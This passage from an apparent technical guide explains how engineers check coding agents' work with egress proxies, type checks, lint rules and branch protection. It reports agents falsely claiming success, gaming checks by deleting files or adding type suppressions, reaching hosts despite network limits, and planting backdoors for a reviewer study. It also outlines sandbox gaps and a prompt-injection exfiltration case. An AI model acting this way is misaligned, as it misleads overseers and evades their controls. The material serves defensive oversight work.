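Some of this checking can be automated. Yang and colleagues used a language model to build a detector that compares each claim in a report with the record of the agent's work. It found 86.98 percent of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 90.93 percent of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. The same model found 59.71 percent when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. The detector's verdicts are still a model's judgements, so it is better suited to choosing which reports a person should read than to blocking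 a merge.

The second condition is harder to meet with an agent than with an employee, who can lose a job or a reputation over a false statement. For an agent, the deterrent has to come from the surrounding system. If the server reruns the tests and rejects the change when they fail, the agent gains nothing from a false report. In training, a grader can deduct reward for a claim that the log contradicts. Where neither happens, falsely claiming success is the easiest way to finish a tedious job.

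An agent's admissions of failure deserve more weight than its claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, the record did not support nine of the final reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but the pattern is plausible because training may reward false claims of success, while an agent has little to gain from falsely admitting failure. An engineer can usually act on "I did not finish the upload" right away, but should check "everything works" before relying on it.

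For the invoice export, the sentences in a final message might sort as follows.

| Sentence in the agent's message | What could confirm it | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | A test run that the server starts on the uploaded version | Whether the tests match what the accountants need |
| "I sent data only to the accountants' server." | The log of a proxy that all outgoing traffic must use | What the transfer contained |
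| "I did not test the upload." | The absence of an upload in the harness log | Whether the upload works |
| "I treated refunds as negative invoices." | The code and a sample file | Whether the accountants want them that way |
| "I left out telephone numbers to protect privacy." | The columns in the exported file | Whether privacy was the reason |

The last two sentences are worth reading even though no program could approve them. From the statement about refunds, the engineer learns what to ask the accountants. She can't verify the motive given in the statement about privacy, but she doesn't need to, because the column's absence from the file is what matters for the customers.

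## Egress proxies: controlling where data can be sent

If the invoice agent reports that it sent data only to the accountants' server, the engineer can check that claim against an egress proxy's log. How much she can learn from the log depends on how the proxy works and which traffic must pass through it.

### The path of one request

GitHub publishes an open-source firewall for agents that run in automated workflows. The agent works inside a container, an isolated environment with its own network settings, and a program called Squid acts as the proxy. GitHub's *Security Architecture* follows a single request to the host `api.github.com`:

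1. A program that the agent started opens a connection to the host on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic.
2. A firewall rule in the container matches the connection and rewrites its destination, so that it arrives at the proxy instead.
3. The proxy reads the name of the intended host. In encrypted web traffic the name normally travels unencrypted in the client's first message, so the proxy can read it without decrypting anything.
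4. The proxy compares the name with a blocklist and then with an allowlist. It refuses a name that is on neither.
5. The proxy either connects to the host and passes data in both directions, or returns the error "403 Forbidden".
6. The proxy logs the decision. According to GitHub's *Network Permissions*, the firewall logs all network activity for audit.

The second step makes the control external. Programs usually find a proxy through environment variables, which any program can ignore, so a proxy that relied on them alone would be advisory. GitHub's rule redirects the connection even if the program ignores those variables. GitHub Next's *Security Architecture*, an earlier edition of the same document, adds that the redirection applies to the agent's process and any process it starts.

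Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gets the same result by blocking every network route except the proxy. Anthropic's documentation describes a sandbox that the operating system enforces around the agent's shell commands. On Linux, a sandboxed command runs in its own network, with no connection to the outside. On macOS, the operating system by default blocks connections other than the one to the proxy. A program that ignores the proxy variables therefore can't connect, even to a host on the list.

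Plain `ssh` and most database drivers are programs of this kind. If the accountants accept files only over SFTP, which runs on top of `ssh`, the agent's test upload would fail. Anthropic suggests excluding the command from the sandbox, but an excluded command has no network limits. Anthropic also warns that the agent can edit an excluded script in the working directory, and advises the developer to review the script before each run. Excluding a command to make one legitimate upload work could therefore let the agent connect to any host.

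An allowlist contains domain names, but whoever controls a name's DNS record chooses the numerical address where the data is sent. Claude Code's proxy therefore looks up each allowed name and refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses, such as the developer's own machine. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs a similar check. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the check as best-effort, because a name's address can change between the check and the connection. Also restricting traffic at a lower layer of the network would add protection against hostile DNS records.

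The same allowlist entry can admit different hosts in different tools. In GitHub's firewall, `accountants.example` would also admit every subdomain, such as `upload.accountants.example`, while in Codex it would admit only that exact host.

### Two requests from the invoice job

Suppose the company's list contains the accountants' upload server. The agent sends the server a sample file to test the export. A few minutes later, a software package that the agent installed tries to contact a host nobody has heard of. In simplified form, Squid's log might read:

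```
14:02:11  CONNECT  upload.accountants.example:443  TCP_TUNNEL  200
14:05:37  CONNECT  stats.unknown.example:443       TCP_DENIED  403
```

`TCP_TUNNEL` means that the proxy passed an encrypted connection through, and `TCP_DENIED` that it refused one. Neither line relies on the agent's account.

The first line shows that a program behind the proxy opened a connection using the accountants' hostname at 14:02. It doesn't show what was in the file. It also doesn't confirm that the data reached the accountants, because the program supplied the hostname itself. Anthropic warns of domain fronting, in which a program gives a permitted hostname when it opens the connection, but uses the encrypted request inside to reach a different host on the same shared service.

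The second line records a failed attempt but not the reason for it. The package may have been reporting usage statistics, or the agent may have been following an instruction that an attacker planted. Knowing which command made the request would help to distinguish these cases. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has its own firewall, a separate product from the workflow firewall. When that firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request, the page on which people review the change, with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it.

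The proxy can refuse a connection whatever the agent's reason for making it. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a bug report that asks the agent to run a short script and share the output. The script sends the latest commit message to an outside server. The proxy can block this because the server isn't on its allowlist, whereas a person or program reading the bug report would have to recognise it as a trap.

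A log with no entry for an unknown host is weaker evidence, because it shows only that no traffic reached the host through the proxy. Traffic could still have reached it if there was another way out. The proxy around the agent also covers only the development work. Once the export is merged, it runs on the company's production servers, which need their own proxy and list of approved hosts to enforce the rule when the export runs on the first of each month.

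### Decrypting the traffic

To inspect more than the host name, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic. It presents its own certificate to the agent's program in place of the accountants', decrypts and examines the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real server. Programs reject this certificate unless they trust its signer, so the company must first install the proxy's signing certificate inside the sandbox.

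The check can then admit one path on a host and refuse the rest, or admit only some methods. A method is the verb at the start of a web request, such as GET, which normally fetches something, or POST, which normally sends something. OpenAI lets users of Codex cloud, the version that runs on OpenAI's servers, restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. The Protocol Institute describes proxies that scan the body of each request for access keys, including keys disguised by a common text encoding, and block a match even when the host is approved. This works for keys because many have a recognisable format. A scanner could also find telephone numbers in the invoice file, but the file doesn't contain the information needed to determine whether the accountants need them.

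In exchange, the company has to trust the proxy, because passwords and customers' invoices pass through it in readable form, and anyone who takes control of it can read or change them. If the proxy logs request bodies, the log becomes another copy of customer data that the company has to protect. The agent's program receives only the proxy's certificate, so it depends on the proxy to verify the accountants' certificate.

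By default, Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt traffic. An experimental setting turns on decryption to keep credentials away from the agent, but it adds no content filtering. Sandboxed commands receive a placeholder instead of the real password, and the proxy substitutes the password only in requests to hosts that the user has approved for it. The invoice agent could then test the upload without holding the accountants' password, and a placeholder sent anywhere else would be useless to the recipient.

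A company that wants such filtering can connect its own proxy, but that proxy must then do all the filtering, because Claude Code's lists of allowed and denied hosts no longer apply to traffic that goes through it.

### Defaults in three products

The vendors have different default settings. The MCP servers in the table are programs that give an agent extra tools through a standard interface called the Model Context Protocol.

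| | Default | Who can edit the list | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sandbox | Off; once on, the list starts empty | The developer, unless an administrator locks the list | Built-in web tools, MCP servers, hooks, excluded commands |
| Copilot cloud agent | On, with a recommended list | Organisation owners and, unless they forbid it, repository administrators | MCP servers, setup steps, anything outside the GitHub Actions environment |
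| Codex on a developer's machine | No network access for commands | The developer, subject to administrators' requirements | The web search tool, which has its own setting |
| Codex cloud | No internet access while the agent works | Whoever configures the environment | Setup scripts, which have full internet access |

When a command needs an unlisted host, Claude Code's response depends on the mode. In the ordinary interactive mode, it asks the developer to decide. In "auto mode", the agent names the hosts it needs and a classifier reviews them together with the command. In the mode that skips permission prompts, the proxy lets unlisted hosts through. A person or a model therefore decides in the first two modes, and the list restricts nothing in the third. The allowlist becomes a mechanical control under the working definition when someone turns on one of two settings. One refuses every unlisted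 host, and the other does the same but accepts allowlist entries only from the organisation's centrally managed settings.

Commands can also run outside the sandbox in two other ways. If a component the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside, subject to an approval that depends on the mode. Administrators can disable both behaviors if they know about them.

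GitHub's recommended list lets Copilot download what most projects need, such as operating system packages and libraries for popular programming languages. The firewall also always allows certain hosts that Copilot uses to work with GitHub. Since April 2026, an organisation's administrators have been able to set the firewall for all their repositories at once and stop repository administrators from adding hosts (GitHub, *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). By default, repository administrators choose the settings, so a company that wants one list for all its repositories has to impose it.

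GitHub says that the Copilot firewall applies only to processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, and that sophisticated attacks may get past it. If the invoice agent used an MCP server to query the billing database, the firewall would not restrict that server's outgoing traffic.

Codex has the strictest defaults, but it is easy to misconfigure. On a developer's machine, one setting gives commands network access and a separate one turns on the proxy. If a developer changes only the first, commands get unrestricted internet access. With both on, the proxy blocks all hosts if the allowlist is empty, and a rule that denies a host overrides one that allows it. A third setting, also off by default, exports a record of the agent's activity to a monitoring system, so a company that wants to audit Codex centrally must set this up beforehand.

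Codex cloud runs setup scripts before the agent starts. These scripts install software with full internet access and can use the environment's secrets. The platform then removes those secrets, and the agent works offline unless somebody enables internet access. This limits what the agent can leak, although a malicious package could still do damage during setup.

Users who enable access can choose a preset list of about seventy domains, including `github.com`, `gitlab.com` and `google.com`. The list is convenient because a narrower one can make ordinary tasks fail. But anyone can open a GitHub account, so allowing `github.com` makes it possible to send data to any member of the public who has one. An allowlist's protection therefore depends on who can receive data at the listed hosts. Anthropic warns that broad entries like `github.com` can let data leak.

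Configuration and coverage are not a theoretical worry: in 2026, AI laboratories reported that agents had reached outside systems despite network restrictions.

### Sending too much to the right host

Even a correctly configured proxy with a short allowlist can't determine whether a transfer was appropriate. It also can't detect what the accountants do with the file afterward, such as forwarding it to a contractor or storing it where others can read it.

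Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, start their design from this limit. They argue that restricting an agent's connections keeps it away from unapproved hosts, but that it may still send an approved host too much data. Even without an attacker, an agent authorized to read the customer table may send more of it than the job requires. Access control traditionally authenticates someone and then grants a fixed set of permissions, with little information about the purpose of a particular transfer.

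Telling the agent not to overshare has the opposite weakness, because the instruction takes the purpose into account but relies on the agent to enforce it. Tran and colleagues apply a well-known argument from network design, that a function belongs at the endpoints of a connection when only the endpoints can perform it completely. They reason that an agent that attackers can manipulate cannot reliably block its own leaks, so this function belongs outside the agent.

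Tran and colleagues propose putting norms about information into the check itself. They take these norms from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, in which whether a flow of information is proper depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes. Medical details may properly go to a health application, but sending them to a restaurant-booking service is a violation. Every time data moves, a point on the network would evaluate a function, `check_flow(sender, recipient, task, labels)`, where the labels record what kind of data it is.

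For the invoice export, two evaluations might look like this:

```
check_flow(billing agent, accountants, monthly export,
           {invoice number, date, amount})                    = allow
check_flow(billing agent, accountants, monthly export,
           {invoice number, date, amount, telephone number})  = deny
```

Both requests go to the same host, so an ordinary egress proxy would admit them. The second fails because somebody at the company wrote a rule that monthly exports must not contain telephone numbers. Once that rule exists, a program can apply it without making a judgment.

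The difficulty is now in labelling the data correctly. If the agent supplies the labels, they are self-reports, and it can label a file of telephone numbers as amounts. The company could instead derive the labels from the database, where the telephone column is easy to identify. But an agent that has read a telephone number can write it into a free-text field, and the new text carries no label. A cautious system could treat everything the agent writes after reading the customer table as customer data. This would close the gap but also block many harmless requests.

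Tran and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which an attacker might manipulate the context the agent supplies to get an improper transfer approved. They also criticise earlier systems for leaving the application of norms to a model, which makes enforcement probabilistic, but their own design departs somewhat from that argument. It sends the harder cases to a "semantic engine" that weighs the user's intent and the current task, and that receives policies including a list of approved models. The verdict in those cases would still be a judgement, though one made outside the agent. The paper is a proposal without experiments, so nobody yet knows how many transfers the plain function could settle.

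A second part of the proposal is closer to existing practice. An agent would be blocked from sending any data by default. For each task, a trusted authority would issue a revocable permission that names the destination, the type of data and the purpose. The invoice agent's permission would let it send invoice fields to the accountants for the monthly export, and would expire when the job ended. How finely to define such permissions is an open question, according to the paper.

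Even perfect labels would not solve the problem that the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He asked how to let a program work on confidential data without letting it pass any to the program's owner. Blocking the program's files and messages isn't enough. If the owner charges for the program's use, he must receive a bill, and the program can encode information in it. The program can also signal through effects not designed for communication, such as how heavily it loads the computer, which another program can observe.

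The invoice file, like Lampson's bill, is a permitted channel. A malicious agent restricted to approved columns and one recipient could still encode information in the order of the rows. Restricting Codex cloud to GET requests leaves a similar gap, because the requested URL can contain data. Removing every such channel would mean sending the accountants nothing. The allowlist does limit who could receive leaked data, which is most of the protection the company needs against a careless agent. If the agent is hostile, the attacker still needs access to an approved host.

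## Type checks and lint rules: checking code before it runs

Type checks and lint rules read the source code without running it, whereas an egress proxy acts on a running program. They can therefore stop a mistake in the invoice export before the export runs on real invoices. Type checks and lint rules cover two of the five rules in the example: amounts must use the `Money` type, and code must not build SQL from strings.

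### A type check, step by step

Suppose the billing service is written in Python and already has a function that adds a line to an invoice. The agent writes the last two lines below.

```python
def add_line(invoice: Invoice, amount: Money) -> None: ...

price = 19.99
add_line(invoice, price)
```

The number 19.99 is a `float`, Python's ordinary type for numbers with a decimal point. A type checker such as Mypy processes the code as follows:

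1. It records the declared types. `add_line` takes an `Invoice` and a `Money`, and returns nothing.
2. It infers the types that nobody declared. Since 19.99 is a `float`, so is `price`.
3. At the call, it compares the type of each argument with the type the function requires in that position.
4. It finds a `float` where the function requires `Money`, prints an error and exits with a code that signals failure.

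```
error: Argument 2 to "add_line" has incompatible type "float"; expected "Money"
```

The comparison in the third step follows a general rule for function calls:

*f* : (*T*₁, …, *T*ₙ) → *R*, and each argument *e*ᵢ has a type *S*ᵢ with *S*ᵢ <: *T*ᵢ ⟹ *f*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ) : *R*

<: means "is a subtype of", so a program can use a value of the type on the left wherever it requires the type on the right. If every argument fits, the whole call has type *R*, which the checker can use to check the surrounding expression.

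Compilers already reject model-written code in this way. In *LACUNA* (2026), a language model supplies missing pieces of a program written in Scala. When the model put `null`, the marker for a missing value, where the program required text, the compiler reported "Found: Null" and "Required: String". It also rejected code that handled only red and green when the declared colours were red, green and blue. The same check could catch an export that handles paid and unpaid invoices but omits refunds, provided the programmers had declared all three kinds.

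Python ignores declared types when a program runs. Without Mypy, the agent's code would put 19.99 on the invoice and might fail much later, when another function looked up the amount's currency. *OptTyper* (2020) explains that the compiler for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, erases type annotations when it produces JavaScript, so they have no effect on the running program either. In both languages, a type check constrains the agent only if something outside the agent, such as a server that blocks the merge, refuses code that fails the check.

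### Soundness and completeness

A checker can mistakenly accept a bad program or reject a good one. Let *P* be the property it should establish, for example "when this program runs, no function that requires a `Money` receives anything else".

```
sound:     if the checker accepts a program, the program has P
complete:  if a program has P, the checker accepts it
```

A checker is sound if it misses no violations and complete if it raises no false alarms. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects all code is sound and one that accepts all code is complete.

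A sound type system guarantees *P* for every input and every path through the code, including a branch that runs only when a customer's refunds exceed the month's invoices, whereas tests cover only the inputs somebody tried. But type checkers also raise false alarms. If the code assigns a `float` to `price` only when a month has more than 31 days, the `float` never reaches the invoice, but a typical type checker still rejects the program because it doesn't detect that the condition is always false.

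The guarantee also extends only to what the types express. *Steerability via constraints* gives the example of a function that declares its result as a `float` when its contract requires a number from 0 to 1. In the billing service, that could be a tax rate. Both 0.19 and 19.0 are floats, so a function that returns 19.0 passes the check and overcharges the customer's tax a hundredfold. A refinement type, which adds a condition to an ordinary type, would close this gap:

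Rate = { *r* : float | 0 ≤ *r* ≤ 1 }

*Refinement Types for TypeScript* (2016) describes a checker that adds such types to TypeScript. Python programmers more often use a validator, which tests each value while the program runs and so catches the bad rate only when the function returns it.

A type annotation can be wrong and still pass the type check. *Do Machine Learning Models Produce TypeScript Types That Type Check?* (2023) describes a function whose parameter should hold another function. LambdaNet, a model that predicts types, annotated the parameter as text. The compiler found no conflict because the body tests whether the parameter is a function and uses it only if the test succeeds. But the test fails whenever a caller passes text, as the annotation requires. A coding agent usually writes both the annotations and the code, so it can make the same mistake in both and pass the check.

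### What gradual typing gives up

Python and TypeScript let programmers add types to some parts of a program and leave others without, an approach known as gradual typing. It lets a team convert old code a file at a time, but it comes with ways around the check. Mypy accepts all three of these calls, and each passes a `float` to `add_line`:

```python
amount: Any = 19.99
add_line(invoice, amount)

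add_line(invoice, cast(Money, 19.99))

add_line(invoice, 19.99)  # type: ignore
```

`Any` is compatible with every type in both directions, so a `float` fits `Any` and `Any` fits `Money`, even though a `float` doesn't fit `Money`. The `cast` makes the checker treat the number as `Money` without converting it. The comment on the last line is a suppression, which makes Mypy discard the errors it finds there.

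TypeScript has equivalents of all three, as well as an exclamation mark that asserts a value isn't missing. Its designers gave up soundness to stay compatible with existing JavaScript. *Refinement Types for TypeScript* lists several unsound features, including `any` and the treatment of missing values as members of every type. TypeScript still has `any`, but it has since added an option that checks for missing values.

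According to Bogner and Merkel's *To Type or Not to Type?* (2022), teams usually use `any` while migrating a JavaScript project to TypeScript, and replace each `any` with a real type over time. Microsoft discourages frequent permanent use. But `any` can also enter a program without anyone writing it, because TypeScript by default gives that type to a function parameter with no annotation. *Dynamic Program Slices Change How Developers Diagnose Gradual Run-Time Type Errors* (2025) asked developers to state the types in a short program, shown as plain text without a code editor's hints. Of 30 complete submissions, 15 contained mistakes about how `any` behaves.

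### An AST lint rule, step by step

A type check can't enforce the rule about SQL, at least not in the usual setup, because a dangerous query and a safe one are both text. A lint rule can look at how the code builds the query. It works in six steps:

1. The linter reads the source text.
2. A parser turns the text into an abstract syntax tree.
3. The tree represents each construct, such as a call or an addition, as a node with its parts below it.
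4. A visitor, a routine that walks the tree, goes to every node in turn.
5. At each node of the right kind, the rule compares the node and its parts with a pattern.
6. If they match, the linter reports the line.

For a call that joins a customer's name into a query, the tree looks like this in simplified form:

```
Call
├── function:  Attribute "execute" of "db"
└── argument:  BinOp (+)
               ├── BinOp (+)
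               │   ├── Constant "SELECT amount FROM invoices WHERE customer = '"
               │   └── Name "name"
               └── Constant "'"
```

`BinOp` is Python's label for an operation with two operands, which here joins two pieces of text. `JoinedStr` is its label for text with values inserted into it. A short rule can look for a call to something named `execute` whose first argument is either a `BinOp` or a `JoinedStr`.

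```python
import ast

class SqlFromStrings(ast.NodeVisitor):
    def visit_Call(self, node):
        if (isinstance(node.func, ast.Attribute)
                and node.func.attr == "execute"
                and node.args
                and isinstance(node.args[0], (ast.BinOp, ast.JoinedStr))):
            print(f"line {node.lineno}: SQL built from strings")
        self.generic_visit(node)

SqlFromStrings().visit(ast.parse(source))
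```

Here are three snippets from possible versions of the export, with line numbers. The last snippet takes up two lines.

```
1  db.execute("SELECT amount FROM invoices WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")

2  db.execute("SELECT number, amount " + "FROM invoices WHERE month = ?", [month])

3  query = "SELECT amount FROM invoices WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
4  db.execute(query)
```

The rule reports lines 1 and 2.

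Line 1 is a true positive. If a customer registers under the name `x' OR '1'='1`, the query's condition becomes true for every row, and the export contains everyone's invoices.

Line 2 is a false alarm. The programmer split a long query into two pieces of fixed text to keep the line short. The code passes the month separately, and the database inserts it as a value at the question mark, where it can't change the query. But the argument is still a `BinOp` in the tree, so the pattern matches.

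The rule misses the query on lines 3 and 4, which is as dangerous as the one on line 1. It misses it because the argument on line 4 is a `Name`, the node for a variable, and the rule doesn't trace where the variable got its value.

The engineer could reverse the pattern and report every call to `execute` whose first argument is not a single piece of fixed text. This is the allowlist approach again, and it catches line 4. It also reports harmless code that keeps a fixed query in a variable, and it still misses a call through another name, such as `run = db.execute` followed by `run(query)`. More elaborate tools avoid many of these errors by tracing values through variables and function calls, but they take longer to run and are harder to understand.

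Even this simple rule is more accurate than a search of the raw text, which can't distinguish code from a comment that mentions code. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) searched pull requests for security weaknesses using text patterns. An early pattern for unsafe file paths also matched ordinary import statements, which inflated the count for that class of weakness about 150-fold. Kraishan then restricted the pattern to calls that open a file, which a syntax tree directly distinguishes from imports.

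### Rice's theorem

A rule that checks the text of a program, such as whether a file contains the word `execute`, can avoid all misses and false alarms. No rule can do this for what a program does when it runs. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others don't.

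No checker can always tell whether a program ever sends data to an unapproved host. Suppose one could. Take any program *A*, and build a program *B* that first runs *A* with its network access switched off and then sends one byte to an unapproved host. *B* sends the byte if and only if *A* finishes, so the checker's verdict on *B* would reveal whether *A* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every program.

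So anyone who builds a checker for behaviour has to accept some compromise. The checker can miss cases, as the SQL rule misses line 4. It can raise false alarms, like the type checker that rejects code for a 32-day month. It can restrict the language so that the hard cases never arise. The company might forbid direct database calls and require a function that accepts only fixed queries with separate values. Or the checker can sometimes give no answer, like a proof tool that stops at a time limit. The server should then refuse the change.

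The theorem concerns all possible programs, so it doesn't prevent a checker from being right about every program one company writes. Engineers can often make that more likely by keeping the code simple.

### Standard rules and house rules

*Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,551 rules in five popular Python linters, including Mypy. Nearly half of the rules concern good practice, a quarter concern style, and 19 percent concern wrong uses of objects, such as using a variable before defining it. No rule appears in all five tools, but Ruff and Pylint together cover over 80 percent of the rules. On 1,000 projects, Ruff typically finished within a second, whereas Pylint with all its rules on could take more than 1,000 seconds. This difference matters if the check runs on every upload.

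None of these tools includes a rule that this company's amounts must be `Money`. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) measured how much standard rules miss. She planted 31 defects in pull requests to ten open-source projects. Most of the defects broke the project's own rules, such as a ban on console output in certain code. Nine free tools with their default settings found 8 of the 31. A commercial checker, CodeAssure, found all of them, but Wynter's company sells it. A team that wrote rules for the free tools would presumably find more than eight. Someone has to write those project-specific rules or use a tool that generates checks from a rules file.

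Wynter also found that agents can satisfy a check by removing what it checks. Three Claude models each made five attempts to fix each of 25 of the pull requests, guided by the checker's findings. When nothing checked for deleted files, the models cleared the defects by removing or emptying a newly added file, or by undoing a rename, in 19, 29 and 17 of the 125 runs each model made. Counting only cleared defects would treat these runs as successful repairs. With a deletion check on, the numbers fell to 7, 2 and 0. The invoice agent could likewise clear a lint violation about SQL by deleting the file with the query, and the accountants would then receive no export even though the lint rule passed.

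### Escapes in agent-written code

An agent that can't fix a type error can still suppress it. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 pull requests by agents with 269 by people, all of which changed types in TypeScript projects. Agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per pull request, compared with 0.24 for people. They also used more casts and more assertions that a value isn't missing.

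The gap is small by the usual convention, with a standardised effect (Cohen's *d*) of 0.32. A difference of 1.92 with that effect implies a standard deviation of about 6, so a minority of pull requests with many `any`s probably accounts for much of the gap. The counts are per pull request, not per line, and agents may have written longer pull requests. GitHub Copilot removed more `any`s than it added, while Cursor added 2.46 for each one it removed. The study didn't look at what happens when a user forbids `any`.

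Lee and colleagues conclude that agents put getting the code to compile ahead of lasting type safety. They may be right, but a count of keywords can't establish an agent's priorities. Projects accepted 45.8 percent of the agents' pull requests and only 25.3 percent of the people's, which Lee and colleagues find surprising. However, projects rejected 42.6 percent of the agents' pull requests and 2.6 percent of the people's, so most of the people's had no decision. Among pull requests with a decision, projects accepted about 91 percent of the people's and 52 percent of the agents'.

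The evidence on security patterns conflicts. Kraishan found at least one, such as SQL built from strings, in 2.9 percent of agents' pull requests and 4.6 percent of people's, in public repositories with more than 100 stars. Rates varied from 1.6 percent for Cursor to 9.5 percent for Claude Code, whose pull requests had a median of 495 changed lines, against 52 for people's. *SWE-chat* (2026), which analyses real users' sessions with agents, reports that "vibe-coded" commits, where the user leaves the coding to the agent, introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of human-only commits. Both results could be right, because the studies used different methods and samples. *SWE-chat* used Semgrep, a tool that matches patterns in parsed code, while Kraishan searched the text of added lines. People may also take more care over a contribution to a popular project than over their everyday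 work.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how often agents and people write suppression comments. A baseline for people does exist. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, found 7,357 suppressions in 46 Python projects that use Pylint, or about one for every six files. They describe both a warning and a suppression as a triple:

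(file, line, kind of warning)

In the simplest case, a suppression hides a warning if all three parts match. A suppression at the top of a file or function can hide every warning of its kind below it. In the ten projects that Hu and colleagues studied closely, 50.8 percent of suppressions hid no warnings, often because someone had fixed the problem and left the comment behind. Developers commonly added suppressions because of false alarms or misleading messages, which are legitimate reasons.

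A leftover suppression can still do harm. Among 1,537 suppression histories, Hu and colleagues found 59 that may have unintentionally hidden later warnings, at least 184 in total. Suppose the agent correctly suppresses the SQL rule's false alarm on line 2, and a month later another agent replaces one of the fixed halves with a customer's name. The line is now dangerous, but the old comment hides the warning.

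Some systems have agents write suppressions. The agent in *CodeCureAgent* (2025) classifies each warning as real or false, then repairs the code for real warnings and suppresses false ones. *AgenticTyper* (2026) uses agents to add types to old JavaScript projects. If an agent can't resolve an error without changing how the program behaves, it inserts a suppression, and marks it for human review if the error is a genuine bug. After every edit, a script compares the resulting JavaScript with the original and alerts the agent to any difference, so detecting these differences doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

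When an agent adds `# type: ignore` to a line, it asserts that the type error there doesn't matter, and the checker stops reporting the error. For that line, the type check now depends on the agent's self-report. An agent that can suppress a check at will can change the check, so under the working definition the check is a mechanical control only where suppressions have no effect or need someone else's approval.

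### Forbidding and counting escapes

The simplest remedy is to ignore the comments. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that all five Python tools accept settings from comments in the code, the command line and configuration files. Some linters also have an option to ignore such comments. ESLint, the main JavaScript linter, has `--no-inline-config`, and Ruff has `--ignore-noqa`. If the server runs the linter with that option, the agent's suppression comments won't affect the result.

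False alarms then have to be handled another way. One option is a baseline, a stored list of existing warnings that the tool leaves out of its reports. PVS-Studio's *Baselining analysis results (suppressing warnings for existing code)* (2026), a vendor's manual, recommends this for a team that adopts an analyser on an old project and wants reports only on new code. A baseline doesn't require changes to the source files, so the company can keep it where the agent has no write access.

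A team can also ban the escapes. Linters for TypeScript have rules against `any` and suppression comments, and Mypy has a setting that rejects an explicit `Any`. In Python, a rule against suppression comments has to search the source text, because the standard syntax tree leaves comments out by default. Other settings report suppressions that no longer hide anything. *RFR* (Joelsson, 2025), a message from the review of a change to the Java compiler, quotes Archie Cobbs's proposal to add such a warning to the compiler.

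Old code may contain too many escapes for a ban. In that case the server can compare counts before and after the change:

```
merge allowed only if  escapes(after) ≤ escapes(before)
```

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) uses the same comparison for research. It runs ESLint, Pylint and Semgrep on each file before and after every AI-authored commit to separate the problems the commit introduced from those already there. As a merge rule, the comparison lets an agent add a new escape to the invoice total if it removes an old one from unimportant code, so the engineer may prefer a separate limit for the files that handle money.

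Counting takes little effort even on a very large change. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, has been moving from the language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the rewrite, and discloses that Anthropic owns Bun. Rust's compiler enforces strict rules on memory use, but a block marked `unsafe` permits some operations the compiler can't verify. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 such blocks in the then-unreleased port and concluded that most could be removed.

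Bun labels the audit as AI-generated, but it published the search command and the data, so anyone can repeat the count. The conclusion that most blocks are removable depends more on judgement. The total also doesn't show how a human team would have done. Two-thirds of the blocks are due to performance, the original Zig design and the boundary with code in other languages, and people doing the same port would have faced all three.

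### Do constraints help a reviewer?

Code that passes every check can still be malicious. *Steerability via constraints* includes a small experiment on whether checks make such code easier for a reviewer to catch. Its author, Thomas Winninger, had a strong model insert 11 backdoors (hidden, deliberate weaknesses) into a Python codebase of about 500 lines. None of them made a test fail or broke an enforced rule. The reviewer, a small open model called Gemma 4 e4b, read one function at a time and answered a separate question on each pass, such as whether the code matched its description.

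The codebase had two versions with the same behaviour. The constrained version used stricter lint rules, a type checker, more precise types, and data structures that code can't modify after creation. Each of its modules also stated the conditions its code must always meet. In half of the runs, the reviewer also received the output of a 200-line tool that looks up the declarations and descriptions of related code. Recall is the share of backdoors that the reviewer caught, and precision is the share of its warnings that were correct.

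| Codebase | Lookup tool | Caught | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | No | 6 of 11 | 54.5% | 100% |
| Unconstrained | Yes | 9 of 11 | 81.8% | 100% |
| Constrained | No | 9 of 11 | 81.8% | 88.9% |
| Constrained | Yes | 10 of 11 | 90.9% | 95.7% |

Constraints and the tool each improved recall, but constraints also caused some false alarms. Two of the backdoors were confined to a single function and depended on what the code meant rather than how it looked. The reviewer missed one of these in all four conditions.

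Winninger calls the results preliminary, and they are fragile. Catching one more or one fewer backdoor changes the result by nine percentage points. An earlier prompt, which asked the reviewer to look for everything in a single pass, reversed the effect. With eight backdoors in the code, the reviewer caught five without constraints or the tool and four with both.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from types and lint rules. Without the tool, constraints helped the reviewer catch three more backdoors, all of which broke conditions that applied across the codebase. The constrained version stated those conditions next to the code, while the other version kept them in a separate file. Winninger acknowledges that the design mixes the effect of this placement with the effect of the types and lint rules. The appendix is inconsistent about whether the reviewer received the separate file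 when it had neither constraints nor the tool. If it didn't, part of the improvement came from telling the reviewer the rules. A fairer comparison would put the same written conditions next to the code in both versions and vary only the types and lint rules.

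## Branch protection: controlling what is merged

Branch protection is a group of settings that make the server hosting the company's code refuse changes to a branch, such as the shared main version, unless stated conditions are met. It can block a merge when a type check or lint rule fails. It also enforces the fourth rule of the invoice example, which covers tests and approval.

### From proposed change to merge

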